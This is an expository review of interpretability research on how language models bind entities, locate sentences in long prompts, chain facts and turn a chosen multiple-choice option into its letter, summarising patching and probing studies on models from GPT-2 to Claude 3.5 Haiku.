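Order works well as a pointer in short lists, but it becomes unreliable in long ones. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, found that models combine it with two other routes. An example with three people and three objects shows how to tell them apart:

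```
Prompt 1: Ann has the cup, Joe has the key, Tim has the pen.
          What does Tim have?
Prompt 2: Joe has the cup, Ann has the pen, Tim has the key.
          What does Ann have?
```

The right answer to both prompts is "pen". Suppose we take the state at the last token of prompt 2, just before the model retrieves the object, and insert it at the same place in prompt 1. The model's answer then depends on what that state contains.

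| Route | What the inserted state contains | Answer in prompt 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | "the second pair" | key |
| Lexical | "the pair with Ann" | cup |
| Reflexive | a pointer to "pen" | pen |

With only three objects, one of the predictions has to match the original answer, so an answer of "pen" could also mean that the patch had no effect. Gur-Arieh and colleagues avoid this by using longer lists, in which all three predictions can differ from the original answer.

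The model needs the reflexive route because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. In "Tim has the pen", the state at "Tim" can't contain anything about the pen, which comes later. If the question is "Who has the pen?", the model can't find Tim by searching for a name marked with "pen". It must first use "pen" to find a pointer to Tim. As expected, the models relied mostly on the reflexive route when the requested item came first in its clause and mostly on the lexical route when it came last.

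Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. In lists of 20 groups, the positional route dominated at the beginning and the end, but in the middle it accounted for only about 20% of answers. Many of the other answers came from groups near the indicated position, as if the model knew only roughly where to look. They described the combination with a simple formula for the score of each item i in the list:

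```
score(i) = positional weight × bell curve around the indicated position
         + lexical weight,   if i belongs to the entity asked about
         + reflexive weight, if i is the item pointed to
```

The bell curve is wider in the middle of the list. With fitted weights, the formula's predictions scored about 0.95 against the output of Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google, on a scale where 1 means identical probabilities. A version that used only the exact position scored 0.44, slightly worse than treating all the items as equally likely. These figures come from patched runs in which the three routes point to different items. In an ordinary prompt, all three point to the same item, so a model can often answer correctly even when one route is weak.

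This experiment can't distinguish the pointer from the answer, because both lead to "pen". Gur-Arieh and colleagues separated them by changing the second prompt so that its answer was a word absent from the first. In our example, Ann might have a map in prompt 2. When they inserted the state from just before retrieval, the model did not give the absent word, because the pointer had nothing to point to. When they inserted the state from one layer later, the model gave the absent word. In this small model, then, selecting the answer and copying it are separate steps, one layer apart.

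When a word appears more than once in a prompt, a model may have to select the right mention. Boguraev, Yao and Mahowald (2026), in *France or Spain or Germany or France*, studied sentences in which someone will go to France or Spain for physics, or Germany or France for maths. They took the model's state at each of the two mentions of "France" in a restatement of the options and inserted it at a later, ambiguous "France". The state from the first mention made "for physics" a more likely continuation, and the state from the second made "for math" more likely. Since the word was the same, the difference must have come from the context attached to it. This result concerns binding, and the model doesn't have to work anything out to produce either continuation.

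### Finding a sentence in a long prompt

In a long document, the relevant sentence may be thousands of tokens away from the question. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for the attention heads that retrieve it. They used needle-in-a-haystack tests, which hide a sentence in a long, unrelated text and ask about it. One such sentence says the best way to spend a sunny day in San Francisco is to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park.

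A head's retrieval score is the fraction of tokens in the hidden sentence that it copies. A head counts as copying a token when the token it attends to most is in the hidden sentence and is the one the model outputs. A head that copies nine of ten tokens scores 0.9. Only 3 to 6% of heads had an average score above 0.1 over about 600 tests per model. Switching off the top 50 heads, around 5% of the total, brought every model's score on the needle test below 50, while switching off random heads did much less damage. With some of the top heads switched off, a model might still mention the sandwich from the hidden sentence but leave out the park.

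The retrieval score depends on where a head reads and what the model outputs, so a high score doesn't show that the head itself supplied the token. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) points out that the score also misses heads that retrieve by meaning, for example to paraphrase a passage.

Later work also challenged the idea of a small, fixed set of retrieval heads. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, applied the same criterion to each token separately. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 13 heads met it at a typical step, but 238 of the model's 1,024 met it at some point. Switching off the heads active at each step reduced accuracy much more than switching off the same number of heads from a fixed list. Some heads from the fixed list became active in place of those switched off at each step, but they couldn't make up for the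 loss.

This comparison is somewhat unfair to the fixed list. Lin and colleagues ran each step once to see which heads were reading the token that the model was about to output, then switched off those heads and ran the step again, which was likely to do considerable damage. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) avoids the problem by choosing heads on one set of inputs and testing them on another. Removing the chosen heads from Qwen and Gemma models still disrupted their ability to produce the next item they needed from a list. All these studies concern selection and copying. The hidden sentence already contains the answer, so the tests can't show whether the model could have derived it.

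### What if the prompt contradicts the model's training?

If a prompt says that corn is blue and then asks what colour corn is, copying gives "blue" and recall gives "yellow". A model that can do both needs some way to resolve the conflict, and there is evidence that copying and recall depend on partly different components.

When Wu and colleagues switched off the retrieval heads completely, a model asked about San Francisco recommended the Golden Gate Bridge instead of the sandwich mentioned in the document. This is a reasonable answer for someone who hasn't read the document. In Mistral-7B, switching off these heads lowered scores on questions about recent news articles by up to 23%, but made little difference when the model answered exam questions and maths problems without written reasoning. Wu and colleagues suggest that those answers come mainly from knowledge stored in the MLPs. If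 so, a model that fails to copy may still give a plausible answer based on its training.

The other names in the experiments on Qwen3-8B may have a similar explanation. The model learned Orwell's first name, "George", in training, and it appeared when the experimenters had disrupted the exact copy. In steering experiments by Farahani and colleagues, models switched to copying more readily than back to recall, which suggests that the prompt has an advantage when both sources are available. But none of these experiments measures how often a model repeats a false statement about something it knows well, so they are better evidence of where the two answers come from than of which one the model will give.

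### Combining several facts

Some questions give all the necessary facts without stating the answer. Feng and Steinhardt extended their capitals task to include such questions. The prompt says that Elizabeth lives in the capital of France and that the person living in Paris likes tan, then asks which colour Elizabeth likes. The model has to link Elizabeth to France, France to Paris, and Paris to tan.

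LLaMA-65B answered 73 to 79% of these questions correctly. When Feng and Steinhardt swapped the binding IDs of the two people or of the two countries, accuracy fell to 24 to 28%, as expected if the model now gave each person the other's colour. Swapping both sets restored it to 71 to 77%. The experiment shows both selection and computation, because the intervention changed which country the model selected, and the later steps led from that country to a different colour. The final word, "tan", is still in the prompt, so the model can copy it once it has worked out which colour to give.

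Hong, Dikkala and colleagues (2024), in *A Implies B*, traced a longer chain through individual attention heads. Their problems look like this:

```
Rules: If A or B, then C. If D, then E.
Facts: A is true. B is false. D is true.
Question: Is C true or false?
```

Given a few solved examples, the model writes a short proof that starts with the relevant fact, "A is true". Hong and colleagues studied how it chooses the first token, "A". To choose it, the model has to find the rule about C, look up the facts about A and B, and determine which one makes the rule apply. Gemma-2-9B solved about 83% of these problems and Mistral-7B about 70%.

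They found four kinds of heads in both models and in the larger Gemma-2-27B. The table gives the attention shares of one head of each kind in Gemma-2-9B for the example above.

| Kind of head | Reads from | Reads to | Share of attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-locating | "C" in the question | "C" at the end of its rule | over 85% |
| Rule-moving | the colon before the answer | "C" in the question | about 50% |
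| Fact-processing | the colon | "A is true" | about 60% |
| Decision | the colon | "A" in the facts | about 80% |

The decision heads probably copy "A" in the same way as the name movers in GPT-2 copy "Mary", although most of the evidence is about which positions the decision heads attend to. If so, copying is the last step of a computation in which earlier heads determine which token to copy.

To test whether these heads are enough, Hong and colleagues let 13 of them work normally and fixed every other head in the model to its output from a prompt with a question about E instead of C. The model's margin for "A" over "D" was still 94% of its usual size. When they also fixed the decision heads, the margin reversed in favor of "D". Removing the fact-processing heads reduced the margin to 17%.

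Since the two prompts differ only in the letter asked about, this test mostly measures selection, or how the question leads the model to one rule rather than the other. Experiments that change the evidence are more relevant to computation. When Hong and colleagues swapped the truth values of the facts, the fact-processing heads had the largest effect on the answer. In Gemma-2-27B, which also had to solve problems with "and", they found heads that read the logical word itself. When A is true and B is false, the model should cite A for "or" and B for "and". Replacing these heads' states with those from a prompt containing the other word strongly affected the answer. Together, the experiments show both selection and computation.

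In these problems, the answer's first token always appears in the facts. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) includes some prompts that don't contain the answer. One says that A and B are true, defines C as "not A or not B", and asks for C. No head can copy the answer, "False", from the prompt, and the model has to answer immediately, without writing out any steps.

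Chen and colleagues tested 11 logical rules on two Qwen3 models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They replaced the models' internal states for the facts, the formula or the question with averages, one layer at a time. The facts mattered most in early layers, the formula in middle layers and the question in late layers. This order stayed the same when the formula came before the facts, so it doesn't simply follow the order of the text.

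The original fact tokens also remained important in late layers, especially for harder rules. The models seem to reuse the facts rather than rely entirely on a result passed forward from earlier layers. In Qwen3-14B, Chen and colleagues removed 64 heads that read the words "True" and "False" in the facts. The gap between the probabilities of the right and wrong answers shrank by 0.74, on a scale from -1 to 1. Removing 64 heads with no identified role slightly increased the gap.

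The evidence for Llama and Mistral is weaker than for the Qwen3 models. Chen and colleagues analysed only pairs of prompts that a model answered correctly both before and after a fact changed. Random guessing would get both right 25% of the time. When the facts came first, the Qwen3 models got both right about 76% of the time, but Llama did so only 38% of the time and Mistral 35%, so the pairs analysed for those two may include many lucky guesses. Removing attention heads also gave less specific results in Llama and Mistral. In Mistral, even removing random heads did a lot of damage.

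The study shows that Qwen3 both selects and computes, since changing a fact changes an answer that the model can't have copied. It is less clear where the logical operation takes place. Hong and colleagues found that most MLPs had little effect in Gemma-2-9B, but their test changed only the question, not the facts. Chen and colleagues identified the layers where the MLPs mattered, but couldn't tell whether the MLPs perform the logical operation or only prepare the facts for it.

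## How does a model turn its chosen option into a letter?

A model that has worked out that the train arrives at 4:30 still has to answer "B". The first large study of this step was *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* by Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023). It examined Chinchilla, DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model from 2022, and two smaller models from the same family. The questions came from MMLU, a benchmark of four-option exam questions on subjects from school biology to professional accounting. Lieberum and colleagues scored the models twice, once by the letter of the right option and once by its text.

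| Parameters | Scored by letter | Scored by option text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25% | 27% |
| 7 billion | 26% | 32% |
| 70 billion | 68% | 65% |

The middle model beat the 25% expected from guessing only when it was scored on the text, so it seems to have learned some answers that it couldn't express as letters. The gap is small, and the largest model did slightly better with letters, so the text score isn't simply a measure of knowledge without the effect of format.

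A second test removed the need for knowledge by naming a random token, such as "concent", and asking which of four options matched it. Only the largest model did better than chance. The smaller ones had learnt to answer with a letter but spread their probability evenly over all four, which is a failure of symbol binding.

Lieberum and colleagues suspect that the smaller models failed because multiple-choice questions are rare in training data, not because the task is hard for a small network. Results from later models support this. In *MIB* (2025), a set of tests for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues asked models questions like "A box is brown. What color is a box?" with four lettered options. A Qwen-2.5 model with only half a billion parameters got every question right, while GPT-2 small got 6% right.

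Wiegreffe and colleagues used training snapshots released by Olmo 7B's developers to find when the model learned to turn its chosen option into a letter. On their Colors task, which consists of questions like "Corn is yellow. What color is corn?", accuracy rose from near chance to nearly 100% between 80,000 and 100,000 training steps, while the model was still doing badly on harder benchmarks.

At first the right letter led by only a small margin. If the right letter's logit is 0.1 higher than each of the other three, it gets 27% of the probability among the four, and if it is 5 higher, it gets 98%. Both count as correct, but a slight bias toward another letter could change the first answer. Further training widened the margin on the Colors task. On harder benchmarks it often stayed small even at the end of training, including on questions the model got right.

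### The circuit in Chinchilla

To find the components that produce the letter, Lieberum and colleagues measured how much each attention head and MLP directly changed the logit of the right letter on six MMLU topics where Chinchilla did well. From this they subtracted the component's average effect on the four letters, because raising all four logits equally doesn't change which letter the model favors. For example, a head that adds 2 to the logit of "B" and nothing to the others has an average effect of 0.5 and a net effect on "B" of 1.5.

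Chinchilla has 80 layers of 64 heads each, 5,120 in total. Of all its components, 45 (32 heads and 13 MLPs) accounted for 80% of the total positive effect. When Lieberum and colleagues patched in the outputs of all 45 from a question with a different correct letter, the model recovered most of its accuracy on that other letter. The heads fell into four rough groups according to which positions they attended to from the last token of the prompt.

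| Kind of head | Where it reads | Apparent role |
|---|---|---|
| Correct letter | The letter of the right option | Copies that letter |
| Single letter | Mostly one fixed letter, whatever the answer | Unclear |
| Uniform | All four letters about equally | Unclear |
| Amplification | The last few tokens of the prompt | May strengthen a signal that is already there |

Each correct letter head can in principle answer any question by itself, whereas a head that always reads "B" would need other single-letter heads, and even together they only might be able to. Most of the 13 MLPs were also specialised, and strongly raised one or two letters when those letters were right.

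A correct letter head needs to know which letter to read. Lieberum and colleagues traced part of this information back to heads that they call content gatherers. In the train question, the circuit would work like this:

1. At each letter in the list, MLPs build up a representation of the letter's identity. They do this in the same way for right and wrong options.
2. At the last token of the prompt, content gatherers read the end of the right option, "4:30", and write what they find into the residual stream.
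3. The correct letter heads use this information to form a query that matches the key at "B".
4. They read "B" and raise its logit.

The best evidence for the second step concerns one head in layer 24. It had little direct effect on the letters, yet patching it changed the answer a lot, so it must act through other components. Lieberum and colleagues then changed only what this head contributes to the queries of the correct letter heads. Those heads shifted their attention towards the letter that was right in the other question. Two more heads had a similar effect and also attended to the end of the right option. Sometimes they divided their attention between the ends of several options, as expected if the model were uncertain.

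Lieberum and colleagues describe their analysis of this part of the circuit as preliminary, and they have no firm explanation for two of the results. First, the two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects when patched. Second, on questions where "B" was right, patching almost any of the 45 components lowered the logit of "B" instead of raising it.

### Why plain induction does not explain it

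A model could turn its chosen option into a letter with a circuit much like induction. Earlier heads could copy the letter "B" forward to the tokens of "4:30". A later head would then use the option's content to locate the right time and retrieve the letter stored there.

Chinchilla's correct letter heads attend to the letters themselves. Since "4:30" comes after "B", the state at "B" contains nothing about it, so the head can't find the right letter by searching for one marked with the right time. Its query must already specify which option to look for.

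A head could still find the right letter without any prior choice, because the state at a letter can contain information about the options before it, including whether the right one has already appeared. It could exclude every letter that comes after the right option and, among the rest, attend most to the one with the most wrong options before it. In the train question, this rule gives "A" a score of 0 and "B" a score of 1, and excludes "C" and "D", so the head would select "B". Lieberum and colleagues think that one of the heads they studied may use a version of this rule.

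For the correct letter heads, there is evidence against the idea that each letter is marked as right or wrong. If it were, the average query over many questions would be enough to find the right letter. But when each query and key was split into its average and the part that varies between questions, only the product of the two varying parts distinguished the right letter from the others, so the query must contain information about the choice.

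### What the correct letter heads match on

Lieberum and colleagues next asked what the query and the key have in common. They used 1,024 questions to find the few directions in which a head's queries and keys vary most. Three directions accounted for about 65 to 80% of the variation. When they kept only these three, the heads attended to the letters as well as before.

The number three is not very surprising, because four points always fit in three dimensions. The keys for the four letters formed the corners of a tetrahedron, and the queries for each answer pointed towards the matching corner, though with more scatter. It is more informative that the heads can choose between the letters using only these three dimensions of their queries and keys.

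The corners could stand for places in a list (first, second, third, fourth) or for the particular letters A, B, C and D. Lieberum and colleagues tested this by changing the prompts. Removing the introductory sentence or replacing the line breaks between options with full stops or semicolons made little difference. With random capital letters as labels, such as O, E, B and P, the three directions recovered only a third to a half of the loss. The directions therefore seem to encode both place and letter. They don't simply encode a token's distance from the start of the prompt, since the patched questions had different lengths.

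When the options were labelled 1, 2, 3 and 4, Chinchilla did poorly on the task, and the correct letter heads contributed nothing. In the cases Lieberum and colleagues examined, the information to be copied was intact at each number, but the heads barely attended to it. They could still have copied the correct label if they had attended to it.

They summarised a correct letter head in a short program, which amounts to this:

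```
query  = place of the chosen option, held at the last token
keys   = place in the list, held at each option letter
values = identity of each option letter
source = the option letter whose key best matches the query
raise the logit of the value at source
```

They warn that this is only a first approximation, because the model, unlike the program, does not work equally well with any labels. They add that it gives little guidance on how the head would behave with odd labels such as 1, 2, C, D.

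Other models mix place and letter in different proportions. Wong and colleagues compared the states at the option letters before and after shuffling the labels. In Qwen3-8B, shuffling substantially changed how the states were arranged, which suggests that place and alphabetical order are entangled. In Llama-3.2-3B, the arrangement depended more on the order of the list. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) identifies four copying heads in Qwen2.5-VL, a model that answers questions about images. For every set of labels, these heads were among the ten that focused most sharply on a single label, but their sharpness varied with the set. This is evidence of where the heads read, but it doesn't show what they write.

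### From place to letter in open models

Chinchilla is not publicly available, so other researchers could not check these results on it. Wiegreffe and colleagues studied the same step in Olmo 7B Instruct, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 1.5B. Besides the Colors task and MMLU, they used HellaSwag, in which the model picks the most sensible continuation of a short text.

In Olmo, researchers patched in the last-token state from a version of the question with the right option in a different position. Patching before layer 24 of 32 left the predicted letter unchanged, while patching from layer 24 onwards switched it. Within layer 24, a single attention head was responsible for the effect.

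The letter had no clear lead in the logits at layer 24. Vocabulary projection showed the lead developing over the next few layers, mainly through attention heads in layers 26, 27 and 29. Only one to four of the 32 heads in each layer had a noticeable effect on any of the letters, and some of these heads favoured particular letters. The MLPs raised the logits of all four letters together, so they helped the model answer with a letter but not choose which one. In this respect they differ from the specialised MLPs in Chinchilla.

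Llama and Qwen showed a similar pattern in different layers. The split between one head that determines the answer and later heads that make its letter more likely resembles the split between content gatherers and correct letter heads in Chinchilla. This is only partial evidence of the same circuit, because patching a head measures its effect, not which positions it attends to.

The process changed when the options were labelled Q, Z, R and X. Olmo and Qwen first raised the probability of A, B, C and D, then switched abruptly to the right label, Olmo at layer 29 and Qwen at layer 23 of 28. When the labels were 1, 2, 3 and 4, the models did not first raise the probability of A, B, C and D.

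In another patching experiment on Olmo, Wiegreffe and colleagues took a state from a question with options labelled A to D and inserted it into the same question with options labelled 1 to 4, keeping the correct option in the same position. This time layer 29 had the decisive effect. One explanation they offer is that layer 24 encodes the correct option's position, which was the same in both prompts, and layer 29 encodes the label at that position.

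### Finding the place first, then the letter

Mueller and colleagues tested this explanation directly. Their hypothesis is that the model first computes a pointer to the right option's place in the list, much like the ordering IDs that models use to keep track of people and objects, and then looks up the letter at that place. To separate the two, they paired prompts that differed in both the place of the right option and the letters. Here is an invented example:

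| | Prompt being run | Prompt supplying the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Option letters | A, B, C, D | Q, Z, R, X |
| Place of the right option | third | second |
| Normal answer | C | Z |

If the inserted information is a position, the model should look up the second option's letter in the current prompt and answer "B". If the inserted information is the letter itself, the model should answer "Z". An answer of "C" would mean the patch had no effect.

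Inserting the whole state at a given layer can carry over both the place and the letter. Mueller and colleagues therefore used a method called distributed alignment search to find a small part of the state that affects only one of them. The part for the place consisted of 16 directions. The table gives the percentage of patches that produced the predicted answer at the best layer for each model. The school science questions come from ARC-Easy, a benchmark whose prompts do not state the answer.

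| Model | Colour questions: place | Colour questions: letter | School science: place | School science: letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 96% | 100% | 88% | 94% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 93% | 99% | 84% | 99% |
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 96% | 97% | not tested | not tested |

In Gemma's middle layers, information about the right answer's place among the options moved from the token of the right letter to the last token of the prompt. The letter itself became available at the last token in later layers, as expected if the model uses the place to look up the letter.

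This is better evidence for a pointer than the geometry of Chinchilla's heads, because the model combined a place from one prompt with a letter from another. But the method searches for directions that behave as the hypothesis predicts, so it is more likely to find them than a method that searches without a hypothesis. Mueller and colleagues also kept only pairs of questions that the model answered correctly. And their hypothesis takes the pointer as given and doesn't explain how the model works out which option is right.

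These models did worse with unfamiliar labels, although a pointer should work with any labels. On the school science questions, replacing the usual labels with random letters lowered accuracy from 93% to 86% in Llama, from 79% to 57% in Gemma, and from 73% to 26% in Qwen. The questions and options were the same, so most of the loss probably comes from the step that turns the chosen option into a letter. This fits the finding in Chinchilla that the match between query and key depends partly on the letters themselves.

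A similar division appears in tasks without option letters. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) used prompts that list two pairs of tokens and then repeat the first token of one pair, so the model has to supply the second. Swapping the two pairs changes the position of the right pair but not the tokens. One set of heads produced similar outputs whenever the right pair was in the same position, regardless of the tokens. The outputs of a second set also depended on the token. The first set seems to retrieve a pointer, and the second a token. The comparison covered only 20 problems. It is also weaker evidence than an intervention, because it only shows what the heads' outputs represent.

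### Heads that choose better than the model answers

In *Listening to the Wise Few*, Tulchinskii, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2024) looked for cases where a model chooses the right option but outputs the wrong letter, reading the choice from a single attention head. For each option, they multiplied the head's query at the last token by its key at the line break after the option, leaving out the model's adjustment for the distance between tokens. They took the option with the highest result as the head's answer.

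They call heads that do this well select-and-copy heads. For example, when the question asks which singer appeared in the 1992 film *A League of Their Own*, one such head in the middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B attends strongly to the line break after the option "Madonna". On a simple task that asks which option matches a given word, the 20 best heads were at least 98.5% accurate in English, Italian, French and Russian.

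Every question had two extra options that were never correct, "I don't know" and "None of the above", which help identify heads that aren't really choosing. With four options, a head that always picks the last one scores 25%, the same as a head that picks at random. With six, the head that always picks the last option scores nearly zero and the random one about 17%, while a good head's score hardly changes.

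The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B on four benchmarks. CosmosQA tests reading comprehension, and HaluDialogue tests whether a model can choose the best reply in a conversation. The corrected column shows results after adjusting the model's letter probabilities for its general preference for some letters over others.

| Benchmark | Model's letter, no examples | Corrected letter, no examples | Best head, no examples | Model's letter, five examples | Best head, five examples |
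|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 59.0% | 62.4% | 63.4% | 63.7% | 62.0% |
| CosmosQA | 80.6% | 84.7% | 84.0% | 86.1% | 85.4% |
| HellaSwag | 38.8% | 63.0% | 63.4% | 63.6% | 64.9% |
| HaluDialogue | 51.2% | 58.3% | 57.0% | 61.3% | 67.0% |

On HellaSwag without examples, the head was almost 25 percentage points more accurate than the model's own output. The middle of the model therefore contained the information needed for a better answer, but the later layers did not use it. Correcting the letter preferences closed nearly all of the gap, so most of these errors seem to arise when the model produces the letter. Five solved examples had much the same effect. On HaluDialogue, however, the head kept a clear lead even with five examples.

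The largest gap calls for the same caution. On HaluDialogue, a head in Llama-3.1-70B scored 68.7% and the model itself 18.9%, hardly better than guessing among six options. The model was evidently failing at the format, so it was easy to beat. The advantage also isn't universal, since the best head in Llama-3-70B did slightly worse than the model on MMLU and HellaSwag.

The comparison also favours the heads because Tulchinskii and colleagues chose the best of many using labelled answers to 5% of the questions, which the uncorrected model did not have. They also propose a way to choose heads without labels, which ranks heads higher if they attend strongly to the ends of the options and lower if they nearly always prefer the same option. The top-ranked head was good in each of three models they tested, but some other highly ranked heads were not.

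Tulchinskii and colleagues tested whether the model relies on these heads by zeroing the outputs of every head that chose better than chance. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy fell almost to chance, much further than when they removed the same number of random heads. In two models with further training, accuracy still fell a lot, but in some cases no more than when they removed random heads. Those models may therefore depend less specifically on the select-and-copy heads.

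Despite their name, select-and-copy heads are closer to content gatherers than to correct letter heads, because the line break they use comes at the end of an option's content. Without solved examples, the keys at the letters were almost useless for predicting the answer. With five examples, some heads predicted it well using the letters, so there may be more than one kind of select-and-copy head. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) describes "decision heads" that read mainly from option content. It likewise places them closer to content gatherers, because they determine which option's information moves forward, not which letter the model outputs.

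Heads that read the end of an option could still copy its letter if the model has already stored the letter there. Lieberum and colleagues ruled out this induction-like route for Chinchilla's correct letter heads. However, Feng and Steinhardt found that Tulu-13B stored an option's letter at the end of the option. Models may differ in how they connect an option to its letter, or they may use both routes at once.

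The interventions by Wiegreffe, Mueller, Tulchinskii and their colleagues all used open models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. The results are good evidence that several families of models separate the choice of an option from the choice of a letter, but they don't show whether the much larger models of late 2026 do it in the same way.

### Which part of this is copying?

Looking up the letter at a given place counts as copying, because the output depends on which letter is there. The clearest evidence comes from experiments by Mueller and colleagues. When they changed only the place, the models usually output the letter at the new place in the current prompt.

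Copying may not account for the whole logit of "B". Olmo and Qwen raised the probability of A, B, C and D even when the options were labelled Q, Z, R and X, which can't have come from copying the options' letters. They had presumably learnt in training that the second option is usually "B". This association may also contribute to the logit in ordinary prompts, where copying would produce the same letter. In Chinchilla, it could come partly from the MLPs that favour particular letters, since an MLP can't read a letter from another position.

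In both routes, the model needs the position of its chosen option before it can produce the letter. In Olmo, largely the same layers produced the letter on the Colors task, where the prompt states the answer, and on HellaSwag, where it doesn't. The letter step therefore seems to depend little on how the model chose the option.

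## When does the model decide which option is right?

A model can only look up the letter of an option it has already picked. There are two simple accounts of when it picks one. It may score each option as it reads it. In the train question, it could work out 4:30, mark 4:20 as wrong and 4:30 as right, and then only have to find the option marked right at the final colon. Or it may read all four options without judging them and wait until the end to compare them with the question.

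The order of the prompt matters because the model's state at the end of an option can reflect the question and any options before it, but nothing that comes later. The model can't revise that state after reading the rest of the prompt.

"Early" and "late" can refer to a token's place in the prompt or to a layer's place in the model. A model can judge an option at an early token but in a fairly late layer, because an attention head in layer 20 can carry to the colon whatever the previous layers have written at "4:30".

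### Scores at the end of each option

Wiegreffe and colleagues patched only the last token, which can miss a choice the model made at an earlier token. Wong and colleagues therefore looked at several places in the prompt. They tested Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which has 28 layers, and Qwen3-8B, which has 36, on 2,365 science questions from ARC-Easy and 100 colour questions that state the answer.

They first recorded the residual stream at the line break after each option and trained a probe to distinguish the right option from the wrong ones. They trained it on the science questions because the right option in the colour task might stand out just because it repeats a word from the question. The probe did poorly in early layers, improved through the middle layers and stayed good to the end. Without retraining, it also picked the right option in every colour question, from layer 12 onwards in Llama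 and layer 20 onwards in Qwen, so the signal is not specific to science questions.

These results fit the idea that models score options as they read them. But the researchers, not the model, compared the four scores and picked the highest. To find out when the model itself might have picked an option, Wong and colleagues trained a second probe to identify the right option from a single state. They tested it at the line break after the last option and at the tokens of "Answer: (", which ended their prompts. The probe worked well in the middle layers at the line break, but at the answer tokens it did badly until the late layers, where it improved sharply.

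### Separating the winner from its letter

In an ordinary prompt, the second option is always "B", so a probe that detects "second" gets the same results as one that detects "B". Wong and colleagues separated the two by shuffling the letters while leaving the option texts in order. The train question might then look like this:

```
C. 4:20
A. 4:30
D. 4:40
B. 4:50
```

After the letters are shuffled, the right option is still second, but its letter is now "A". A probe trained on ordinary prompts will output "second, B" if the state contains the option's position and "first, A" if it contains the letter. Wong and colleagues didn't retrain the probe, so it couldn't adapt to the new letters.

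| Where the probe reads | Place of the right option | Letter of the right option |
|---|---|---|
| Line break after the last option | Readable in middle layers | Not readable in any layer |
| End of the answer prompt | Not readable in late layers | Readable in late layers |

The position of the winning option is thus available as soon as the model has read the last option, but its letter appears only near the output. This agrees with the patching results of Mueller and colleagues, in which models found the position first and then looked up the letter. Wong and colleagues conclude that the models choose an option before the prompt asks for an answer and bind it to a letter afterwards.

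### Does the model use what the probe can read?

Wong and colleagues also edited these signals to test whether the models use them. To edit the score at the end of each option, they changed the state only along the one direction that the probe reads.

Suppose 4:30 is the second option in the original prompt, and 4:20 and 4:30 trade places in an altered one. The right answer changes from "B" to "A". The experimenters run the altered prompt, insert scores from the original, and check how far the model moves back towards "B". They can match the options in two ways:

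- By letter. The high score of the original "B" goes to the altered "B", which is now 4:20, and the low score of the original "A" goes to 4:30.
- By content. The high score of 4:30 goes back to 4:30, which already has a high score.

Another version of the experiment swapped the letters and left the texts in place. The table gives faithfulness, the fraction of the logit gap that the edit closed.

| Options matched by | Llama, letters swapped | Llama, texts swapped | Qwen, letters swapped | Qwen, texts swapped |
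|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Content | -0.01 | -0.28 | 0.05 | 0.00 |

Wong and colleagues suggest that this signal is tied to the letter, because it transfers only between options with the same letter. A simpler explanation is that the direction records whether an option is right. Matching by content would then replace one high score with another, which should have no effect. Matching by letter would give the high score to a wrong option, which the model then tends to choose. Under either explanation, the models use the scores, Llama more than Qwen.

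By contrast, replacing the whole state with the original closed the entire gap in Llama and 76% of it in Qwen. The letters had been swapped and the options matched by content, so the two states at the end of "4:30" differed in little except the letter before it. The end of an option therefore seems to hold the option's letter as well as its score, as Feng and Steinhardt found in Tulu-13B.

The results were different for the signal for the overall winner. Wong and colleagues replaced the part of the state that the four-way probe reads. At the line break after the last option, this had almost no effect on the answer, even though the probe could identify the winner's place there. At the final opening bracket, it had a strong effect, with faithfulness above 1.

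The design of the test explains part of this null result. When only the letters are swapped, the right option is still second. The line break contains the right option's position, so the edit inserts information that was already there. But swapping the texts does change that position, and the edit still had almost no effect.

One possible explanation is that the model doesn't use the winner signal at the line break. At the last token, it may read the scores directly from the ends of the four options, which would explain why editing them there worked. The signal at the line break would then be a by-product, like the country that Merin could read at the last token of a prompt but replace without changing the answer. Another possibility is that the model stores the winner in several places, so editing one copy has little effect. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and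 Wong and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from comparing edits that change different numbers of directions.

The strong effect at the final bracket is also less informative than it seems. The signal there is close to being the output letter, so changing it should change the answer regardless of how or when the model chose. The state at the line break contains enough information to identify the chosen option, but the final answer doesn't seem to depend on that copy of the information, so this evidence doesn't show that the model has committed to an option by then.

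### Correct-answer features in Claude

More evidence for scores on individual options comes from a much larger commercial model. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a question about the year the Second World War ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as the options. They split the model's internal states into features, which are directions that tend to be active when a recognisable concept is present. One group of features was active on correct answers, including "1945" in this question.

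The method also shows which features cause a head to attend to a token. At the end of the prompt, a fairly small set of heads attended to the option with the correct-answer features. These heads tended somewhat to attend to correct answers in any context, and did so more strongly when the prompt called for a multiple-choice answer. When Kamath and colleagues weakened the correct-answer features on the tokens of option "B" and strengthened them on the tokens of "A" or "C", the model's answer changed. As in the edits of the Llama and Qwen scores, the model could choose a wrong option if that option had a high score.

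This detailed account covers a single easy question, and Kamath and colleagues could not fully trace how the model computes the correct-answer features. The part of the circuit they could see combined "end of World War 2" in the question with "1945" in the option, but their method left much of the information from other tokens unexplained.

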